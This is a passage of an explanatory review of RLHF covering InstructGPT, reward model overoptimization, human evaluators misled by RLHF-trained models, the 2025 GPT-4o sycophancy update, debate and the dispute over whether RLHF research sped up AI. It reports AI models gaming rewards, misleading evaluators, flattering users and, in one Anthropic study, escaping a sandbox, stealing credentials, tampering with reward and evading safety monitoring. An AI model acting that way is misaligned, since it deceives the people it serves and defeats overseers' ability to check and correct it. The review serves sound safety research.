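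Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. The figure was still 71 percent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt that included examples. Labellers preferred even the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

People preferred the small model to one a hundred times its size because it was better at doing what the prompt asked, not because it knew more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, this 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved.

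Training the largest model by reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. It made the models worse at some standard language tests, a decline the researchers called an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by mixing some ordinary next-token prediction back into the third stage, which worked better than strengthening the KL penalty.

### Forty people and their preferences

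OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants took a test that measured how well they spotted sensitive text and how often their rankings of answers matched the researchers'. Those who passed were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison to save money.

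Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the models had learned the preferences of these contractors, who were following instructions that the researchers wrote, about prompts that OpenAI's customers chose to send. To see how much the results depended on particular people, the researchers hired a second group that had produced no training data and had not taken the test. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first did. But it came from the same two companies, so its ratings are weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

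Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the researchers' instructions to labellers, which included rewarding modesty about what one knows. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Labellers also put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but did the reverse in the final tests. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too. It produced about 25 percent less toxic output than GPT-3 when prompted for respectful text, but more when prompted for toxic text.

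The project also let the safety researchers test RLHF, which the paper calls "an important building block" in proposals such as debate and amplification. The paper concedes that work on existing models does not directly address the problems of supervising systems more capable than people. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models had become the default for its customers. ChatGPT followed in November, and Zhou (2026), in *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT*, credits this kind of pipeline with making it so much better than GPT-3. Anthropic had meanwhile trained its own assistant with RLHF, and Kaplan and colleagues describe updating the reward model and the policy every week with new human feedback.

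### How developers train frontier models in 2026

The three stages of InstructGPT are still the standard version of RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) present them that way in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with the same preference formula and penalty. They also cover methods that shorten the process, most notably direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert describes half a dozen competing algorithms for the last stage but considers the data more important than the choice of algorithm.

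The larger change since 2022 is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model does the labeller's job. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes a typical prompt, which contains a conversation, two possible replies and a principle. The model must answer only A or B to indicate which reply fits the principle better, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". Such answers are cheap enough to collect in huge numbers, and people influence the training through the wording of the principles rather than through individual comparisons. The process includes nobody who might point out a mistake to the judge, which is one reason researchers have looked at debate as a replacement.

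Some tasks need no judge. A program can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Researchers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit them with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, because a developer can check enormous numbers of attempts without anyone reading them.

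A widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. Training encourages or discourages each attempt according to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang and colleagues' version still includes a KL penalty, even though no human preference is involved.

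Automatic checks don't exist for creative writing, open-ended questions or many long, multi-step tasks for AI agents. Yang and colleagues describe developers using learned reward models for these tasks, along with AI judges that mark answers against written criteria, or rubrics. They treat all of these scores as proxies for what people want. Some newer methods reward a model for being confident or for giving the same answer repeatedly. These methods need no outside evidence, but they can also reward an error the model makes consistently.

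It is hard to tell how much each source of reward contributes to a leading model, because companies publish little about it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June 2026 release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, reports that the company still pays crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It also reports that training after pretraining aims to give the model the values in a written constitution. Anthropic, at least, therefore still uses human comparisons, but the card does not give their number or their weight against the other methods.

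The newer rewards have not ended the trouble with the old ones. Anthropic's review of the training data for these models has a section on reward hacking and lying in reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which the models train.

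## What happens when the reward model or the human judge is wrong

Training on human judgements can fail in two ways. The reward model may mispredict what people prefer, as it did with the endless rallies in Pong. Or it may predict their preferences correctly when people have misjudged the behaviour, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp. The two failures can look the same during training because the predicted reward rises in both cases.

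### Optimizing past the peak

To measure the harm from a faulty reward model, researchers need to know how good a policy's answers are at many points during training, and collecting that many human judgements would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead replaced the human judges with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized answers for a small model's score and checked them with the gold model. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct, so any gap between the two scores is the small model's error.

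They optimized using both reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it does change the distribution of answers. The KL divergence between the distribution of selected answers and the policy's usual distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

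With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-n closely follows

R = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.1. At d = 1 the gain is 0.9, and at d = 5 it reaches its peak of 2.5. At d = 8 it has dropped to 1.6, and at d = 10 it is back to zero, so all that optimization has produced answers no better than the original policy's. Past that point they are worse. (These values of a and b only make the arithmetic easy. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, while the experiments stopped at 60,000, where d is 3.2.)

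The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(a − b ln d), with different values of a and b. The gain then disappears at 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n.

For quality to fall, the reward model has to be wrong in some systematic way about unusual answers, because random error cannot explain the fall. Suppose a score is true quality plus noise, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores two points above average will then typically be one point better than average, and the other point will be luck. The score exaggerates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of systematic error. If longer answers were always better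 in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any in that data. They had seen InstructGPT-style models do this in other experiments.

The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this kind of drift. In these experiments it worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy from going as far past the peak, but it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

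The problem also arises when the reward model is left out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train directly on the comparisons, and measures quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not exploit the reward model any faster. This is mildly reassuring, but Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes, and they cautioned that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model. They also noted that their set-up leaves out mistakes by human labellers.

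### People who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The 35 evaluators in the first task were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the ten in the second were students with Python experience. All earned more for correct decisions.

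For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model trained on human evaluations of similar arguments and another trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests available. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

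RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved their work more often and judged it less accurately:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
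| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it, so the result came from changes in the work they were judging rather than from carelessness. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which was easy to spot. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests, while the original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58 percent but failed the first test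 an evaluator tried.

### A dispute over the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the original paper's training code. The code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models were not given the stories at all. The policy usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could reward little except sounding convincing. In the programming task, the training code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators.

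Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. This time they supplied the full stories, used a newer language model with a context window long enough to fit them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the new model but again cut the stories short and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from supplying the full stories.

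The first author of the original paper replied that the judges in an earlier experiment did not have the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids for checking an argument. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, rerun the programming task or test the other reward model. They agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

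The criticism greatly weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF, since a developer would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about. The reading task also mixes the two failures, because the reward model lacked a passage that the human judges had. The human results are still useful evidence, because they show that training that rewarded persuasion, in a setting where the truth was mostly unavailable, produced arguments that experienced readers could not see through in three minutes. Such settings also arise in practice whenever a task is too hard for both the model and the people checking it. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

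### The ChatGPT update that pleased its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related fault in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update reached all users on April 25, 2025, and made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

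The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-up can show that a user liked an answer without showing whether it was good for them, which is hard for users to judge when they are being flattered.

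The pre-release tests had much the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

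Several changes were released together, so we cannot tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. People were able to catch the fault within days because flattery is easy to recognise once somebody looks for it. A subtle error in a long proof would not have drawn the same complaints.

### Which problems better RLHF could fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists 23 problems with RLHF. It classes 13 as tractable, meaning that better methods could deal with them within RLHF, and ten as fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take some other method. The paper describes the distinction as soft and some of the cases as marginal.

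Casper and colleagues classify the robot hand problem as tractable, because a developer can show people everything the policy observes. They classify the problem of judging very difficult work as fundamental, because human intelligence is limited and more time or information may not be enough. As evidence, they cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

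This distinction is sensible, but whether a problem is "fundamental" depends on how much help the judge may have. Casper and colleagues define RLHF as collecting human evaluations, fitting a reward model to them and optimizing a policy. If a second AI system points out errors before a person chooses between two answers, the process still fits that definition. Judging difficult work is a fundamental problem for people working alone, but whether it remains one when they have help is an open question.

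Casper and colleagues also sort problems unevenly into tractable and fundamental. They call careless human mistakes tractable because better working conditions can reduce them, although nobody can eliminate them. They say better sampling can and should reduce a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, but they call this problem fundamental because no finite sample can eliminate it. By the reasoning they apply to careless mistakes, the reward model's errors would be tractable too.

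Disagreement among the people who give feedback is a harder case. Published agreement rates run from 63 to 77 percent, and RLHF usually treats disagreement as noise around a single correct answer. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and the KL penalty's strength β is 0.1, the best policy under that reward gives A about 58 times as often as B. This effect, which Casper and colleagues summarize as "the majority wins", turns a 60–40 split among people into a 98–2 split in the model's answers.

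They list this problem as fundamental, but concede in their appendix that it is a limitation of AI alignment in general and not of RLHF in particular. That seems right, because developers who produce one model for everybody have to decide whose preferences count, whatever method they use. They can partly address the problem within RLHF by fitting separate reward models to different groups, as Adikari and colleagues did for their robots' teachers, but someone still has to decide which reward model to use or how to combine them. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still listed differences between annotators among the basic statistical difficulties of RLHF.

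Casper and colleagues also pointed out that developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the test tends to miss errors that the training introduced. The GPT-4o episode two years later closely fits this description. Casper and colleagues recommended combining RLHF with other safety measures that fail in different ways, but admitted that these may be hard to find.

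### More data, more reward models and fresh labels

The most direct reply to overoptimization is to build better reward models. Gao and colleagues found that larger ones supported higher true quality, and that more data helped once there were at least 2,000 or so comparisons. The returns from data seem to be slow, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

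√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41 percent. The formula also suggests how far to optimize. K should grow in step with ln M, because beyond that point the data can no longer tell the policy which answers are better.

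The formula is based on a simplified case in which the quality of each answer is an independent random number with a bell-shaped distribution. The best of m answers then exceeds the average by an amount that grows as √(ln m), and M comparisons can identify the best among only a limited number of answers. Comparing two answers in this case gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalize from one answer to another, but the formula still explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the experiments.

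Another response is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that errors made by only one of them partly cancel out. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles beat single reward models, especially when each model was pretrained separately, rather than only trained on the comparisons in a different order or from a different start. But some reward hacking remained because all the models made similar errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats that limit as established and examines when averaging helps at all. It also attributes large reductions in overoptimization to cautious ways of combining scores, particularly when the labels are noisy.

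Fresh labels worked well in the Atari experiments, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for language models. If developers split the same amount of optimization into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, final quality should rise by b × d × ln k. Each round helps less than the one before, since the second adds 0.69 to ln k, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29.

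In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small models and a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but for most variants the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original policy was also safer, because a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover.

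These remedies bring the reward model closer to the judge but don't correct the judge's mistakes. To help the judge catch errors, researchers have proposed having AI systems write critiques, test cases and, as in debate, arguments for the other side. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most work on AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, although Saunders and colleagues had done so for critiques. Success on ordinary errors may be weak evidence that a method works on misleading ones. One detector that uses a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own training.

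### When cheating on a test spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports that language models that learned to exploit bad rewards on programming tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests, which is more worrying than poor work on the tasks themselves. Anthropic researchers gave the models knowledge of ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained them in some of the environments Anthropic uses for its own models. The rewards came from automatic checks, so the fault was in the checks, not in a reward model or a human judge.

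Outside researchers could not examine Anthropic's models or training environments, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rebuilt the experiment with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems with known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most runs.

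The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the worst run that relied on training documents alone, a 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved 65 percent of the time on a test called Frame Colleague, but at most 5.5 percent of the time on the three other tests reported for it. In a second run with the same settings, the rate on Frame Colleague was 39 percent. When the team combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model misbehaved less than before. Two models also misbehaved more after training on documents about reward hacking, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this in its own models. Some of the effect may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from the cheating itself.

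In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic returned to the question with a much more capable model. They trained it on 80 of the company's environments that they knew could be cheated. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack.

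However, the model's misbehaviour seemed aimed fairly narrowly at getting a high score on the task in front of it, and it appeared well behaved where no grader was in view. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. This differs from the broader misbehaviour in the 2025 experiment and is easier to explain as a habit of pursuing reward that carried over to new tasks. Developers normally try to remove hackable environments, so a model trained on 80 of them shows what could happen if those efforts failed. Milder forms of the habit already occur in ordinary training. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that several companies' frontier models have reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward, without special prompting.

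Qi and colleagues tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. They also found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong with their model.

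## The dispute over whether RLHF research made AI safer

Some people who worry about AI risk think the safety researchers who developed RLHF did more harm than good. They blame RLHF for ChatGPT's success and the commercial race that followed, and say it teaches systems to look well behaved. Christiano answered them in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, in an essay defending his work at OpenAI. His longest exchange in the comments was with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which at the time provided an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk.

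### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Christiano traced his reasons to views he held in 2015. He thought that in the simplest plausible alignment strategies, people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, would rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and training would make the highly rated actions more common. The alternatives required someone to define human values formally, or to define a property such as having little impact on the world.

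He expected simple versions of this approach to have problems, and perhaps to fail completely, because consequences are hard to judge. A system might also behave well only until it was powerful enough to get away with behaving badly (a "treacherous turn"), when it could be too late to correct it. But he did not know whether these problems would make the approach fail before or after AI had transformed society, including alignment research itself. Many possible remedies, such as amplification, also required learning from expensive judgements.

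Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to objected that human judgements were too expensive to train anything with, so they had little interest in the subtler failures. He considered answering them with synthetic feedback alone, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. Christiano and his colleague Alec Radford also built a language prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up.

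### Basic solutions first

Christiano mainly argued that researchers can hardly make progress on the harder alignment problems before building the basic solutions. A warning that RLHF would fail in some speculative way will persuade few people if nobody has built it. Building it also lets researchers see which predicted failures actually happen. He thought much of the earlier work on alignment was necessary only if learning from people took far too much feedback, so the discovery that it did not was useful.

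Debate and several other proposals need the same parts as RLHF, especially a reward learned from an expensive judge. Christiano also valued the engineering experience gained from working on RLHF. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, often dismissed plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replied that some of these plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and that people can build complicated things in small steps.

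He thought each RLHF project still needed its own argument that it would help with an important failure, so a reward model that only made a chatbot more pleasant would not count as an advance in alignment. He was particularly keen on work that got correct answers from AI systems where people cannot easily judge them, and on work that prevented failures too rare or too dangerous to show up in training. He also wanted researchers to study cases where a model seems to have information that its answers to users don't reflect.

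### The charge that RLHF sped up the race

Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their owners by saying controversial things, and he thought RLHF gave companies the fine control they needed to prevent this. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Habryka believed that it had started an arms race between Microsoft and Google. He estimated that the effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He said he had been telling safety researchers for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models.

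Christiano thought other factors contributed more than RLHF to the reaction to ChatGPT. It was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, whereas OpenAI had offered GPT-3 mainly to developers. The public had also not noticed how good language models had become, and he expected people to find out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He was willing to believe that releasing ChatGPT had been "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but thought that training it on good example dialogues instead would have produced much the same reaction.

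Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all spending on AI in 2023, including inside large companies, and put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent on that total. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending does, and because he gave some weight to a much larger effect from the race.

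Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks of acceleration on his figures. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI development by a few days. Nobody had measured the acceleration. Both sides agreed that there was some, but their estimates of its size differed by a factor of perhaps ten.

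### What RLHF added to imitation and prompting

If OpenAI could have built nearly the same product without RLHF, then research on RLHF cannot have caused much of the race. Prompting alone was probably not enough, since labellers had preferred InstructGPT even to a carefully prompted GPT-3. That result is weaker evidence on whether imitation alone would have been enough, because InstructGPT's training also included imitation.

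Christiano pointed to a closer comparison between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI used reinforcement learning against a reward model to train only the later one, and he had seen tests that showed a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data. The earlier model had also learned to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so the comparison does not measure how well a company could have done without human ratings.

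Habryka used Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as his own test case after it became aggressive toward users in February 2023. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced a chatbot that no company could profitably sell. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, and users were planting pages for it to find.

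Sydney is weak evidence because people were guessing at how it was trained. But Habryka's point about reliability is a good one, and tests of average quality don't address it. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about avoiding the rare answer that ends up in the news than about slightly improving the typical one. RLHF could have improved typical answers modestly and made those rare failures much less common.

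### Whether others would have built it anyway

Christiano never doubted that somebody would eventually apply reinforcement learning from human judgements to language models. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that he would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka found this example unconvincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano. The only other capabilities lab he credited with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

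This test could not have settled much. OpenAI and DeepMind published the method together in 2017, so by 2022 no major lab could still have invented it independently. The earlier work in robotics supports Christiano's view that others would have developed it anyway. By 2022 outsiders could also see the method's commercial appeal. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early review, recommended the results even to people interested only in capabilities, because even the smallest InstructGPT model had done so well.

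It is much less clear how soon others would have done it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, warns researchers not to assume that what is obvious to them is obvious to everyone. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew about this for a few years before it became widely known, and labs began training models to do it only after that. RLHF might have been delayed just as long.

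Conjecture also argued that a little progress early on can bring catastrophe significantly closer, because progress is exponential. This doesn't follow from exponential growth alone. Suppose capability doubles every year and a new method gives it a one-off 5 percent boost. AI then reaches every later level about 26 days sooner, whether that level was two years away or ten, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. To bring catastrophe much closer, the method must also raise the growth rate, for example by attracting companies and money that would otherwise have stayed out. Habryka's claim about Microsoft and Google therefore matters more.

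Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would not have gained much time, because people would have kept underestimating AI and then caught up abruptly once they realized their mistake. He preferred that training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since that would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones. Conjecture replied that using up this room for sudden growth, called an "overhang", is the same as discovering capabilities faster, and that nobody knows in advance which capabilities are safe.

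The company also objected that if every alignment researcher reasoned like Christiano, their small accelerations would add up. This is a fair criticism of using the argument to excuse a whole field. One group may achieve little by abstaining alone, since others will probably do the work, but that is no reason to oppose an agreement that everyone abstain. Scott Alexander makes the same distinction for companies in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026). He is sceptical of one company slowing down alone, but agrees with Irving that there are good plans for a global slowdown.

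### Whether RLHF hides bad behaviour

Habryka had also argued in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that RLHF makes unaligned systems appear aligned while they are still fairly weak, so people take the problem less seriously. In more capable systems, he wrote, it gives "a strong incentive towards deception".

Christiano accepted much of the mechanism. He expected that training for high reward would sometimes produce systems that behave well until they can overpower their supervisors, but he thought RLHF made this problem easier to study. Researchers can train a model with a deliberately weak judge and use a stronger one to check what it learned, as Wen and colleagues later did when they showed that RLHF can teach models to mislead evaluators. He argued that without RLHF, developers would have used cruder methods to cover up the same visible faults. He saw little reason to believe that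 embarrassing chatbots would have driven companies to look for deeper solutions.

Other critics thought RLHF was more dangerous than imitation. One commenter argued that a model trained only to predict text stays close to the world that produced the text, and that RLHF distorts that connection in ways nobody understands. The commenter cited the loss of variety in a model's answers and an Anthropic study in which models trained with RLHF expressed a desire to avoid being shut down. Neither example clearly supports the argument. The reports of lost variety concerned text-davinci-002, which was not trained with reinforcement learning, and Anthropic had found much the same statements about shutdown in large models before any RLHF. Christiano suspected that the differences in risk were small and said only experiments could settle the question.

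Experience since then partly supports each side. The sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025 showed that training on approval can make a product worse in ways its makers miss, but users noticed within days. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that parts of alignment are proving easier than people feared, while the hardest problem remains untouched because today's models are not really superhuman. Christiano expected roughly this from a basic solution, and Habryka feared that people in this situation would stop worrying.

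### Later arguments about acceleration

The physicist Michael Nielsen admired the honesty of Christiano's essay but thought Christiano had only partly faced up to how much the work would speed up the development of dangerous systems. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) extended the criticism from RLHF to much of alignment research. He argued that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would make it easier for people to create terrible weapons. He also argued that developers can adapt safety techniques to build less safe models. He cited work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus.

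Esvelt's result shows how cheaply people can remove safeguards from a model they can download, but not how much alignment research speeds up AI. Nielsen argues that a system that does what its users want is not enough for safety, an objection that would still matter if Christiano were right about everything else. In *Which Future?* (2026), he compares the problem to fire, which societies control through building materials, inspections and fire codes rather than by trying to make matches safe.

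A later development also weakens Christiano's claim that RLHF did not seem to improve the capabilities most relevant to risk. Some of the methods behind the recent progress with verifiable rewards still use parts of RLHF, such as the KL penalty. But developers might well have arrived at these methods without RLHF, so the overlap doesn't show how much RLHF contributed to that progress.

One commenter told Christiano that if others would have built RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters because it lets safety researchers get started on whatever comes next. His defence therefore depends on what they did with the extra time. His largest concession was that they could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent those years on something that worked at a smaller scale. He had expected debate and methods that break questions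 into parts to start working on models about the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but these methods needed models roughly a hundred times larger.

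## The 2018 proposal to have two AIs debate before a human judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in May 2018, before the language models it needed existed, so they supported it mostly with theory and thought experiments, plus one small test on pictures of digits. In a debate, a second AI system points out flaws in the first one's answer. The second system might itself be mistaken or lying, so the first needs a chance to reply, and the exchange continues until the disagreement is about something a person can check.

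### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states its answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who won.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

The judge follows written instructions, such as to pick the agent who said "the most useful true thing". Neither agent has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. An agent can also answer that the question is too hard to settle, and should win if it can defend that position. Debate would be useless if this defence always worked, so the instructions have to balance accepting it against rejecting it.

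The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, lying agents will tend to lose to honest ones, and training will discourage lying. Irving and colleagues regarded the truth of the claim as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

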